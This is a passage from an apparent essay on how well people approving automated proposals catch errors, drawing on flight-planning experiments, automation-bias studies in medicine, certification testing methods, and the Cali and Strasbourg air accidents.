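The third case was designed so that the computer would suggest a poor route. A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced scattered thunderstorms, and the computer automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe storms, although a western route was better. It had treated the weather forecast as certain, but Texas thunderstorms are notoriously unpredictable and the two storms might have merged.

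| Version | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route |
|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 |
| Suggestions on request | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, says that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. The numbers are too small to support that claim. If the design made no difference, groups of this size would still show a gap at least as large as 1 pilot versus 4 about 30% of the time.

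The first case provides firmer evidence that suggestions influence pilots. In each group with access to suggestions, nine of the ten pilots chose the computer's route north of a storm. Of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes, two chose that route and six chose a more cautious one farther north. All the routes were acceptable, so none of these choices was an error.

The pilots' spoken comments help explain this. Both groups had the same information available. Those who sketched had to build the route one leg at a time, so at one waypoint they zoomed in and saw how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm. This made them wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Nearly all the others looked at the computer's finished route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine.

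In the Texas case, nine of the ten pilots who received an automatic suggestion also worked out a route on the other side of the weather, compared with five of those who sketched, so they were not being lazy. Several pilots with the automatic version created the western route but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence in its last third. They then accepted the eastern route by default, without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

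As well as offering the approver an alternative, the screen should compare both plans on the same points, including those on which the computer's recommended plan is weak. Here it could have shown each route's distance from the nearest severe storm and how that distance would shrink if the forecast were off by 30 miles. The pilots would then have had to weigh turbulence in the west against a much greater danger in the east.

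Layton and colleagues also found that some pilots planned the first part of the flight using forecast weather when they needed the current weather, apparently without noticing which was on the screen. They recommend making it obvious which one is displayed. The age of an image matters just as much to a surgeon approving a plan.

The experiment only partly supports the idea that people should always work out their own answer before they see the machine's. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who sketched flew south around a storm, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than going north. Three pilots in the sketching group had not looked at the winds. In the Texas case, one pilot who sketched went around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route required. Another chose the dangerous eastern route without any prompting, because he or she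 decided on one waypoint at a time and never compared the two directions.

A designer can keep most of the benefit with less work for the approver by asking for a small commitment first. The pilot might choose north or south before seeing the computer's detailed route, and the surgeon might mark one landmark before seeing all four. If the approver's choice differs from the machine's, the approver has a specific difference to examine. Neither version was tested in these experiments, so the idea is reasonable to test but is not an established remedy.

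### Evidence from another source

Pilots can act on a false message even when other evidence contradicts it. In a 1998 simulator experiment, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a false engine fire message while the other engine indications were normal. Pilots shut down the engine, and many later remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there.

The false memories matter as much as the shutdowns. Some of those pilots would have sincerely told an investigator that they had checked the other indications. They would also have ticked a checkbox labelled "I have verified this", so it would not have stopped them from shutting down the engine.

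The researchers also told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this was a correlation, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. These findings therefore give designers no reason to rely on warning approvers that they will be held responsible.

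It is better to show the approver evidence that might contradict the proposal. A proposal to shut down an engine after a fire warning could appear beside that engine's temperature and vibration, with the other engine's values for comparison. These values must come from sensors other than those that triggered the warning, because a second screen that repeats the fire message may make a pilot more confident without adding any information.

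| Proposal | Evidence that repeats the proposal | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the left engine | The same fire message on another screen | Temperature and vibration from separate sensors |
| Fly the loaded route | A map drawn from the loaded route | The text of the controller's clearance |
| Mill the bone | The fit error from the registration | A landmark that the surgeon did not use for the fit |
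| Cut between these prostate landmarks | The landmarks drawn on the ultrasound image | The surgeon's own reading of the image with the landmarks hidden |

Medical experiments have found the same weakness in radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to about 46%. All of them could see the image, so they had the evidence to reject a wrong suggestion but often did not use it.

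Explanations from the system that made a mistake have a poor record of helping people catch it. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Clinicians' diagnoses of written cases were 73% accurate without AI, and about 11 percentage points less accurate with advice from a deliberately biased model. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. With a biased model, these areas were sometimes irrelevant to the diagnosis, which should have been a warning, but the explanations did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

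Training does not guarantee that people will reject wrong advice either. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases, with advice from a language model, to 44 doctors who had completed a course on using AI. Doctors who received wrong advice in three of the cases scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against about 85% for those whose advice was always correct. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect of wrong advice, but it did not eliminate it.

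These doctors were making diagnoses, not approving a robot's cut. A surgeon planning a cut has a live patient and more at stake than a volunteer reading a case, and both differences could help the surgeon catch more errors. But surgeons are also busier, and an ultrasound image is not obviously easier to read than a mammogram. Until someone runs an equivalent test with surgical plans, these results are a good reason not to assume that surgeons catch nearly every error.

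People do refuse bad proposals when they understand the situation well. Mosier and colleagues describe Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 whose engine broke apart after take-off from Singapore in November 2010. Debris damaged many systems, and the crew spent more than 90 minutes working through a large number of alerts. The aircraft's monitoring system repeatedly displayed instructions for the same actions, even as a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance.

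Eventually the crew stopped following the list and worked out what was still functioning, which gave them a plan, and they landed safely. They could refuse because they had an overall picture of the aircraft that did not depend on any single alert. They had to assemble that picture themselves, and a display of the systems that still worked would have given it to them sooner.

### Time to read and a way to refuse

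Approvers can use this information only if they have time to read it. Olson summarises a review of decision-making research which found that people under time pressure use less information or process it more shallowly. They also give more weight to whatever seems most important and tend to stick with one strategy. An approver under time pressure will probably read the headline of a proposal and skip the consequences listed below it.

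Designers can calculate how early a proposal must appear. Suppose reading a new route takes 10 seconds, comparing it with the chart takes 20 and discussing it with the other pilot takes 10. An aircraft moving at 250 knots covers about 2.8 nautical miles in those 40 seconds. If the proposal appears two nautical miles before the turn, the pilots must either approve it without a full check or miss the turn.

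Olson notes that automation tends to reduce pilots' workload during cruise, when they have little to do, and increase it during departure and arrival, when they are already busy. One solution is to present the descent plan for review during cruise and ask for final consent later. The consent request should highlight any changes since the review, so that pilots don't have to reread the whole plan or trust that it is still the same.

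Locking the approval button for ten seconds is easier to implement but less effective. It gives approvers time to read but no reason to, and it delays those who have already finished reading.

The approver also needs to know what will happen after a refusal. A pilot may accept a doubtful route because rejecting it means programming another one by hand in busy airspace. Olson reports that in a survey of pilots of highly automated aircraft, more than 75% of the problems with overriding automation involved reprogramming it, and far fewer involved taking manual control.

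The screen should offer a practical next step after a refusal. A pilot should be able to correct one wrong altitude and keep the rest of the route, and a surgeon should be able to move one landmark without restarting the plan. The screen should also state what the machine will do in the meantime, such as "continue on present route" or "hold the arm still", because people are more willing to refuse when they know it is safe.

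### A second approver

If one person misses too many wrong proposals, the designer can add a second approver. If each approver misses 25% of wrong proposals and their checks are independent, both will miss the same one 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the time.

The benefit shrinks quickly if the second person sometimes copies the first. If m is the share of errors that each person misses and k is how often the second simply copies, the share that gets past both is

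m × [k + (1 − k) × m]

If the second person copies half the time, this is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or about 15.6%.

Two people can also miss the same errors without copying each other, because some errors are harder to see. Suppose three-quarters of the errors are easy and each person misses 5% of them, while the other quarter are hard and each person misses 85%. Each person still misses 25% overall. Even if neither influences the other, both miss about 18% of the errors, nearly three times the 6.25% you would get by multiplying 25% by 25%. Nearly all the errors that both miss are hard ones.

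Olson says something close to this happens in cockpits. He cites research which found that a second pilot catches relatively few errors because both pilots have a similar awareness of the aircraft and its surroundings. Berman and Dismukes (2010) illustrate this with an imaginary flight on which maintenance staff have left the cabin pressure control in manual mode. Neither pilot notices the setting. When a horn warns them about the cabin pressure, they don't recognise the warning because the same horn is used for the take-off warning, which they hear in tests before every flight. Both pilots lose consciousness.

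The second approver should use a different source of information from the first. In a cockpit, one pilot could check the draft route against the controller's message while the other compares it with the chart, before either says whether it looks right. Olson recommends involving controllers and airline dispatchers, who may have information that neither pilot has. In an operating room, a nurse can check the side to be operated on against the patient's records, which is more useful than looking at the surgeon's screen and agreeing.

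In the earlier example of a worthwhile gate, adding a second, independent approver would raise the catch rate from 75% to 93.75% and prevent another 0.19 units of harm per proposal. But the second review would offset 0.1 units of that benefit, and if either person can refuse, the extra false refusals would offset about another 0.1, leaving roughly no net benefit.

If a wrong proposal did ten times as much harm, the second person would save about 1.9 units for the same 0.2 units of cost. So a second approver makes sense for an engine shutdown or the first cut into bone, but probably not for a route change that the crew can easily reverse.

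## Testing the gate before service

Before an aircraft or a surgical robot enters service, its manufacturer has to show a regulator that people can use it safely. The established methods for this in both fields are good at finding confusing displays and awkward buttons. Neither field requires the manufacturer to measure a catch rate, so a designer who wants to know that rate has to run an additional test.

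### Five ways to show compliance

The FAA's AC 25.1302-1 lists five ways to show that a cockpit design meets the rule on crew error. The last column applies them to the gate for route changes.

| Means of compliance | What the manufacturer provides | Example for a route change |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | A comparison with a system that already has approval | The EXEC key and the draft route work as they do on an earlier aircraft |
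| Design description | Drawings, a description of the layout or a design philosophy | A drawing of the key and the screen |
| Calculation or analysis | An assessment that needs no users | An estimate of how long a crew needs to review a draft |
| Evaluation | A trial in a mock-up, simulator or aircraft, generally without an official present | Pilots review drafts on a prototype |
| Test | A trial on equipment that conforms to the final design, with the certifying official present | Crews review drafts in a conforming simulator |

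The FAA expects stronger evidence for designs that are new, complex or closely tied to other systems. A manufacturer may need to combine several of the five.

A statement of similarity saves a lot of repeated work, but it can mislead when it covers a gate, because the same button can approve a very different proposal. If a manufacturer keeps the EXEC key but adds automatic loading of routes from data link, pilots no longer type the route, which used to make them read it. The FAA warns that two features approved on separate aircraft may be incompatible in one cockpit, so manufacturers should evaluate the cockpit as a whole.

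The FAA is also cautious about what trials can prove, because any result has to be interpreted. If nobody makes an error, the scenarios may have been too easy, incomplete or unrepresentative. If pilots make errors, the design, procedures or training may need to change, but the scenarios may also have been unrealistically hard or the pilots poorly prepared.

The FAA adds that it "is not feasible to establish criteria for error frequency" in these trials. A manufacturer may therefore have to show that equipment fails less than once in 10 million flight hours, while no numerical limit applies to how often pilots miss a wrong route. The FAA's position is reasonable, since a handful of crews could not demonstrate a low error rate and a manufacturer could meet a pass mark by choosing easier scenarios. But an aircraft can then pass certification without anyone knowing whether its gates catch half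 of the wrong proposals or nearly all of them.

### Choosing the crews and scenarios

For the designs that need the most scrutiny, EASA's *CS-25 Amdt 28* recommends trials in which representative pilots fly realistic scenarios. Scenario designers can add a system failure, a request from air traffic control or bad weather to make errors likely. Designers should rehearse the scenarios first to check that they are realistic.

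The pilots should not know in advance which events to expect. EASA also wants the briefing to make clear that the trial assesses the flight deck, not the pilot. This matters for a gate because pilots who think they are being graded will probably check more carefully than usual.

Observers record errors, hesitation, unexpected strategies and what the pilots say to each other. For each error, they note whether anyone detected it and recovered from it, and if so who, when and how. EASA does not accept questionnaires as the only evidence because crews may not be aware of all their errors. The pilots who remembered seeing signs that confirmed an engine fire, when there had been no such signs, are an example.

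EASA will not accept a trial with a single crew member and says three to five is usual. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's guide *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) interprets this as three to five complete crews, or six to ten pilots on an airliner. It recommends including some pilots with close to the minimum flight hours and some with more than 3,000. Pilots who helped develop the design or the scenarios should not take part, and the training beforehand should not focus so much on one failure that crews expect it.

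GAMA also allows one pilot to be a confederate, who knows the script and helps create the situation under study. This is useful for testing a second approver. The confederate could build a draft with a wrong waypoint, say that it looks fine and see whether the other pilot agrees without checking.

These trials matter because manufacturers often guess wrongly about how people will respond, as Boeing did with MCAS. EASA has acknowledged, according to FlightGlobal, that a "disparity may exist" between the crew responses assumed during certification and those seen in practice. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues report in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that aircraft manufacturers check such assumptions through internal processes, and that the industry has no well-established guide to doing so. CATA, a group of certification authorities for large transport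 aircraft, has also found that regulators differ in how they expect the rule on crew error to be applied, much as Cessna predicted.

### Analysing a wrong keypress

GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes a method manufacturers can use to look for possible flight crew errors before there is a cockpit to test. GAMA developed the method after reviewing the reports on the 737 MAX accidents. The method is advisory, and manufacturers may use others.

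The earlier route change, in which the crew fly directly to CORVO, can show how the method works.

A team that includes pilots, system designers, safety engineers and human factors specialists starts by writing down its assumptions that the crew are qualified, rested and trained on the equipment, and that nothing on the aircraft is broken when they board. The team also lists the conditions that could make an error worse, such as cloud and high ground.

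Next, the team breaks the command into actions and checks each one against a standard list of error types, several of which apply here.

| Type of error | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| Failing to act | The pilot builds the draft and forgets to press EXEC |
| Acting on the wrong control | The pilot presses the key beside DELTO, the next waypoint |
| Acting too early | The pilot presses EXEC before the other pilot has seen the draft |
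| Misreading information | The pilot misreads the waypoint in a text clearance |

The team keeps only errors it can reasonably expect in service, such as pressing the key next to the right one, because the two keys are close together and look alike. It would probably exclude reaching up to the overhead panel by mistake.

The team then works out what would happen if nothing prevented or corrected the error. Suppose the pilot picks DELTO during a descent through cloud, and there is high ground on the way there. The aircraft turns, nobody notices and it hits a mountain, so the error is catastrophic. In cruise, well above the terrain, the same keypress might have only a minor effect. The team does this for each phase of flight and uses the worst result.

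After that, the team adds the safeguards, which GAMA sorts by what they do.

| GAMA's type | What the safeguard does | Example | What it can reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Stops the error from affecting the aircraft | The other pilot checks the waypoint before anyone presses EXEC | Severity |
| 1b | Makes the error less likely | A confirmation step or a switch guard | Likelihood only |
| 2 | Helps the crew to notice and correct the error | The map shows the aircraft heading for DELTO | Severity |
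| 3 | Helps the crew to manage effects they cannot fully undo | A terrain warning gives the crew time to climb | Severity |

The team has to explain why each safeguard will be available and effective. It cannot rely on a safeguard that demands exceptional alertness or takes longer to use than the situation allows. If the worst remaining outcome is major or less severe, the team accepts the design. If it is still hazardous or catastrophic, the manufacturer has to add or improve safeguards. The manufacturer may argue that confirmation steps and guards make the error too unlikely to expect in service only after it has considered every practicable measure.

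An extra "Are you sure?" prompt therefore gets no credit for making an error less severe, while a check by the other pilot does.

However, the method can overestimate how reliably the other pilot catches errors. Once the team judges the check effective, the analysis treats the error as caught, although a real pilot might catch only three in four. GAMA also recommends analysing one error at a time, so the team may never consider the first pilot's wrong keypress together with the second pilot's careless "looks good", even though a wrong route usually gets through only when both happen.

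GAMA argues that analysis can cover more errors than trials can, since a rare error may not occur during a trial and trying to provoke it may put the pilots on their guard. It adds that simulator or flight tests may still be necessary to confirm that the team has thought of everything. The analysis is also a good source of errors to plant in a later test.

### Usability validation in surgery

Manufacturers of surgical robots generally follow IEC 62366-1, the international standard for the usability of medical devices. They describe the users and the setting, identify the mistakes that could cause harm, and improve the design through early trials. They finish with a summative evaluation, which checks whether people can use the final design safely. The standard does not specify how many participants this evaluation needs.

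The FDA's guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends testing a device with at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. They should perform all of its critical tasks, which are those that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. Participants should first receive realistic training, then wait before the test so that they can forget some of it, as real users would.

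As in aviation, there is no pass mark for the error rate. The manufacturer examines each error, looks for its cause and decides whether a design change could reduce the risk. A single surgeon who authorises a cut by accident can therefore reveal a serious flaw, even if the other 14 make no errors.

The HYDROS waterjet robot has at least two groups of users, because surgeons use one touchscreen and operating room staff use the other. Under the FDA's recommendation, its manufacturer would need about 30 test participants. Authorising the cut and checking the landmarks that the AI software proposes would clearly be critical tasks.

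According to the FDA's public clearance file, the manufacturer validated the design through simulated use and tests on cadavers. The file lists IEC 62366-1 and an American standard on human factors, with the result "Pass". The artificial intelligence entry is also marked "Pass" and lists FDA guidance on good machine learning practice and on software that helps doctors find abnormalities in medical images. The file does not include the number of surgeons, error rates or a separate result for the authorisation step.

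The public file is only a summary, so the full submission may contain all of this. But a hospital can't tell from the summary whether anyone deliberately misplaced a landmark to test the gate.

A usability test can easily fail to measure the catch rate, the share of faulty plans that surgeons catch. If every plan in the test is correct, the evaluators learn only whether surgeons can find and press the authorisation button, and whether they press it by accident. The test should include a plan with an error that matters, such as a misplaced end-of-treatment landmark, and the correct response should be to move the landmark or refuse the plan.

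### What a small sample can prove

The usual argument for 15 participants is that they find most usability problems. In a 2003 experiment with 60 users of a computer program, Laura Faulkner drew random groups of different sizes and counted how many of the known problems each group would have found. Groups of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. This supports using 15 people to find problems, but not to show that a particular error is rare.

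If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n people in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, one can set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 15 people, the figure is about 18%. The table shows this figure for other sample sizes, along with the chance that each sample would reveal an error that one person in ten makes.

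| People or crews without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate (95% upper bound) | Chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 27% |
| 5 | 45% | 41% |
| 15 | 18% | 79% |
| 59 | 5% | 99.8% |
| 299 | 1% | Almost 100% |

Even if five crews all handle a gate perfectly, nearly half of all crews could still fail. To show that the failure rate is below 1%, a manufacturer needs to test 299 people without a single failure, which would be very expensive with airline crews or surgeons.

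Small samples are more useful for estimating the catch rate. If 15 surgeons each review one plan with a misplaced landmark and all of them catch it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18%. Even then, the catch rate would be 82%, well above the break-even rate of about 20% in the earlier example of a worthwhile gate. A manufacturer that is already bringing in 15 surgeons could therefore learn something valuable by planting one error per surgeon. It would learn much less about accidental authorisation, where even a 1% failure rate might be too high.

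These figures are valid only if the participants resemble the eventual users and act independently. They also apply only to the errors in the test. Fifteen surgeons who catch a landmark in an obviously wrong position might still miss one that is 4 mm off.

### A seeded-error test

In a seeded-error test, approvers review a series of proposals without knowing which ones contain planted errors. A test with 200 proposals, 40 of them wrong, is large enough to give a rough estimate of the share of errors approvers catch. For example, ten surgeons could each review 20 plans, four of them wrong. They would work from recorded ultrasound images, so no patient would be at risk.

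The planted errors should come from the human error analysis and from incident reports. In at least some of them, the machine should do more than the approver expects, since Olson and Sarter's pilots were most likely to miss errors of that kind. Each wrong proposal should contain one error, and the approver must have enough evidence to find it. Other experts should check all 200 proposals beforehand, because an accidental error in a supposedly correct proposal could cause a justified refusal to be counted as a false one.

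The approvers should have the same screen, time and interruptions as in service. The proposals should appear in random order, and the person running the session should not know which ones contain planted errors, because they could give the answer away with a pause or a glance. Observers need to record the reason for each refusal, because an approver who refuses a plan for a reason unrelated to the planted error has not caught it.

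Suppose the test produces these results.

| Proposals | Refused or corrected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Correct | 8 | 152 | 160 |

The catch rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%. The false refusal rate is 8 out of 160, or 5%, with an interval from about 3% to 10%.

The uncertainty is somewhat greater than this, because each surgeon reviewed four of the wrong plans and a careless surgeon may miss several. If the correlation between one surgeon's results is 0.2, the 40 errors give as much information as 25 independent ones, and the interval for the catch rate widens to about 56% to 88%. Having more surgeons review fewer plans each would give a better estimate for the same number of reviews.

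False refusals matter as much as catches. The break-even catch rate is 20% if approvers refuse 1% of correct proposals, but 60% if they refuse 5%. At 5%, the gate in this test is probably still worth having, but the lower end of the interval for its catch rate is no longer comfortably above break-even.

An overall catch rate can also hide large differences between types of error. Suppose approvers catch 19 of 20 obvious planted errors but only 11 of 20 subtle ones, for an overall rate of 75%. If four out of five errors in service are subtle, the expected catch rate is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 55%, or 63%. The manufacturer can easily make this correction if it has some idea of which errors the machine will produce.

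### Correcting for rare errors

One proposal in five is wrong in this test, but in service the rate may be one in 1,000. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

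Experts show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added mammograms with known cancers to the normal workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a session where half of the cases had cancer.

By contrast, Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy when they varied the share of abnormal chest images from 2% to 28%. However, they measured how well the radiologists could tell normal from abnormal images overall, and people can keep that ability while becoming less willing to report a problem. All three experiments involved looking for objects or disease in images, which is fairly similar to checking landmarks on an ultrasound scan but less similar to reviewing a route.

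A simple model from signal detection theory shows how much this reluctance could matter. Suppose each proposal makes the approver more or less suspicious, and the approver refuses it when the suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a normal distribution for both correct and wrong proposals, with the same spread, the distance between the two averages is

s = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

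where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. For the test above, s = 0.67 − (−1.64), or about 2.3. Now suppose that in service the approvers raise their threshold until they refuse only 1% of correct proposals. They can distinguish good proposals from bad ones just as well as before, but their catch rate falls from 75% to about 50%.

With the values in the earlier example, this makes the gate more useful. At the lower catch rate, the gate prevents 0.5 units of harm per proposal instead of 0.75, but the burden of reviews and false refusals falls from 0.6 to 0.2. A manufacturer shouldn't assume that every drop in the catch rate is a failure.

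Habituation does more damage because an approver who has stopped reading misses wrong proposals without getting any better at judging correct ones, so s shrinks. A test should therefore always report both the catch rate and the false refusal rate. If both fall, the approvers may just be more reluctant to refuse, but if only the catch rate falls, they are getting worse at telling wrong proposals from correct ones.

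The most direct correction is to run part of the test with fewer errors, but this is slow. At the service rate of one wrong proposal in 1,000, the manufacturer would need 40,000 proposals to include 40 wrong ones, or about 667 hours of reviewing at a minute each. If 2% of the proposals are wrong, it needs 2,000 proposals and about 33 hours. Twenty approvers could review those 2,000 in under two hours each.

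This second session would show a large drop in the catch rate, but not a moderate one. With 40 errors in each session, a fall from 75% to 60% could easily be due to chance. The manufacturer would need about 150 errors per session to have a good chance of detecting a drop of that size. It can get some more information with little extra effort by starting each session with a long run of correct proposals and reporting the first planted error separately, because approvers become more alert once they have caught one.

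Without such data, a cautious manufacturer could assume that approvers will miss twice as many errors in service as in the test. The miss rate nearly doubled in the baggage experiment when tools became ten times rarer, and it more than doubled in the mammography experiment. Doubling the misses lowers the 75% catch rate to 50% and the bottom of its interval from 60% to 20%. If false refusals also fall to 1%, the gate is clearly worthwhile at a 50% catch rate and only breaks even at 20%.

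## How approval failed in aircraft

Accident investigators can often work out what a pilot approved, what the display showed at the time and how long the crew had to change their minds. Accidents can show how approval fails but not how often, because investigators study only the flights on which an error got through, and nobody counts those on which a pilot looked at the map, saw the error and pressed ERASE.

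The Cali accident is the only one here in which a computer clearly held a draft until a pilot accepted it. In most of the others, a pilot gave the command directly, and the protection was a guard, a second display or another pilot's agreement. Designers build approval gates from the same parts, so these failures are still relevant.

### American 965 and the beacon called R

On 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, hit a mountain while descending at night towards Cali, Colombia. Four of the 163 people on board survived. Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, published the official account, *AA965 Cali Accident Report* (1996).

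The approval gate was the EXEC key. American Airlines also required the pilot making the change to verify the coordinates and get the other pilot's approval before pressing it.

The flight was about two hours late, and the captain wanted to save time because the flight attendants needed their rest.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:59 | The controller clears the flight to Cali and asks the crew to report passing Tulua, a beacon on the way |
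| 21:35:28 | The captain tells the first officer that he has entered a direct route to Cali, which removes Tulua from the map |
| 21:36:31 | The controller offers a different runway, which the aircraft can approach straight from the north |
| 21:37:29 | The captain asks to fly directly to Rozo, a beacon near that runway |
| Soon afterwards | One of the pilots enters "R" and executes the change, and the aircraft turns left towards the east |
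| 21:38:49 | The first officer asks where they are |
| 21:41:15 | The ground proximity warning sounds |
| 21:41:28 | The cockpit recording ends |

The pilots took four seconds to agree to the new runway. They then had less than five minutes to find and read another chart, reprogram the computer and descend faster.

The approach chart labelled Rozo "R", so it was natural to type that letter. But in the computer's database, R meant Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá more than 130 miles away. Colombia had given both beacons the same letter, and the database could not hold two Colombian beacons called R. The supplier gave the letter to the one near the larger city and stored the other as "ROZO". Typing R produced a list of 12 beacons that had Romeo, the nearest, at the top and did not include Rozo.

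Investigators repeated the entry in a simulator and saw a dashed line run off the map to the east-northeast, although the airport was to the south. They also restarted the computer from the wreck, and its route page gave the course to R as 066 degrees, whereas Runway 19 points slightly west of south. The pilots therefore had the evidence to reject the draft route, but only if they looked at its direction. Comparing the names on the screen and the chart would have reassured them, because both were R.

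The computer could also have detected that the detour was unusual. According to the coordinates in the accident report, the airport was about 34 nautical miles from Tulua directly and about 284 by way of Romeo. A crew already descending to land would rarely want such a detour, so a warning about it would cause few false alarms.

The voice recording has no sign of either pilot asking for the other's approval. Aeronautica Civil did not determine which pilot executed the change. It blamed the missing check mainly on the time pressure the pilots had put themselves under. Asking might not have helped much, because the first officer had never flown to Cali and was relying on the captain, who had been there 13 times.

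The crew had already approved another change without noticing all its effects. When the captain entered the direct route to Cali, the computer deleted every waypoint in between, including Tulua. The pilots later spent much of their remaining time looking for Tulua, which they had already passed. The deletion was the kind of extra action that pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment found hardest to catch. Boeing had developed software that kept such waypoints on the display, but this aircraft did not have it.

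The aircraft flew east for about a minute before the pilots turned back. By then they were on the wrong side of a mountain ridge, and their new course towards the runway led straight into it. Correcting the heading did not undo the effects of the wrong approval, because the aircraft was already off course and still descending.

The crew had 13 seconds after the ground proximity warning. They added full power and pulled up at once but did not retract the speedbrakes, the wing panels that help an aircraft descend. Aeronautica Civil reported that retracting them promptly could have put the aircraft 150 feet above the point where it hit, and that it might well have cleared the trees. *Boeing 757-223*, an accident summary from the US regulator, the FAA, says it is unresolved whether the aircraft would have cleared them.

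The two authorities also disagree about how much the design contributed. Aeronautica Civil named the deleted waypoints and the mismatched beacon names as contributing factors. It recommended that computers keep the waypoints and that their displays match the charts as closely as possible. The FAA attributed the accident almost entirely to crew error and saw no design flaw that would justify ordering changes to the 757. Aeronautica Civil's view is more convincing, since a pilot who entered the beacon's name exactly as the chart showed it would have got the wrong beacon.

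The main change in the United States was a rule requiring airliners to carry a terrain awareness and warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a terrain map and can warn the crew much earlier than the older equipment could. It is a good safeguard because it works whatever the reason for the wrong route. But it comes after the approval gate, so a pilot can still approve the wrong beacon.

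Training alone had not been enough. American Airlines had used a similar 1992 accident near Kathmandu to teach well over 95% of its pilots, probably including these two, about the risks of automation. It had also begun advising pilots to switch to charts when the computer confused them. Aeronautica Civil concluded that such advice may not affect what crews do when they need it most.

### Air Inter 148 and a number with two meanings

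On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 from Lyon flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg in cloud. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. According to the *Official Report of the Commission of Investigation into the Accident* (1993), published by France's Ministry of Transport and Tourism, the crew changed their approach late because their planned one would have meant a delay. The controller then guided them by radar but did not line them up with the runway soon enough. They suddenly had to line up, prepare the aircraft for landing and start the descent at the same time.

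A pilot could set the A320's descent on the mode panel as either an angle or a vertical speed. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* explains that "-3.3" meant a slope of 3.3 degrees in the angle mode but a descent of 3,300 feet per minute in the vertical speed mode.

At 140 knots, an aircraft covers about 14,200 feet horizontally each minute, so on a 3.3-degree slope it loses 14,200 × tan 3.3°, or about 820 feet, per minute. Entering the same digits in the other mode makes it descend four times as fast.

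The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, and the commission considered it "almost certainly" to have been in vertical speed mode, according to the FAA's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (2022), an English version of the commission's findings. The commission was less certain why that mode and value were set, and called two explanations quite probable in the chapter the FAA titles *Direct Causes of the Accident* (2022). The pilots may have been mistaken about the mode, because they forgot to change it or did not complete the change, or they may have set the wrong value. The commission considered a fault in the panel very improbable but did not rule it out. Aviation Safety Network and the FAA's summary of the Cali accident both present the mode confusion as fact, which goes further than the commission did.

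The pilots set the descent themselves, so they had no proposal from the computer to approve. They had learned to enter an order on the mode panel and then verify both the order and its result on the primary flight display, the main screen in front of each pilot. This check was the closest thing to a gate. But the display didn't show the target value, so the pilots could check what the aircraft was doing but had to look back at the ambiguous number on the panel to see what they had ordered. In recommendations republished by the FAA (2022), the commission asked Airbus to add the target value to the display.

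The crew had very little time. RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* puts the start of the descent at 5,000 feet and the impact at 2,620. At 3,300 feet per minute, that descent would take 43 seconds, and it took slightly longer because the aircraft needed time to reach that rate. The aircraft should still have been at about 4,300 feet at the point where it hit the mountain.

The high descent rate, the unusually low nose and the rising speed were all visible. In its chapter on causes, the commission says the crew failed to notice them partly because they were concentrating on lining up with the runway. The crew also left out many of the required callouts and did not compare their height with their distance from the airport. The display was adequate for normal flying, but its warnings were too weak to alert a crew who had set the wrong value.

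Six weeks before Strasbourg, the captain had caught a larger deviation. While he was flying another A320, its descent rate rose to 5,000 feet per minute for reasons nobody could fully explain, and he overrode the autopilot to level off. He evidently knew how to recognize and stop an excessive descent. He probably missed the one at Strasbourg because he had more to watch.

The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, so the crew did not get even the short warning that the pilots at Cali had. The FAA's summary describes a system that was fitted but not working, though the commission's finding that there was none is better evidence.

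The commission recommended changing the panel to distinguish vertical speed clearly from flight path angle. Airbus later displayed vertical speed with four digits, so 3,300 feet per minute no longer looks like 3.3 degrees. This is better than telling pilots to check the mode more carefully, because they can now notice the wrong mode from the number itself.

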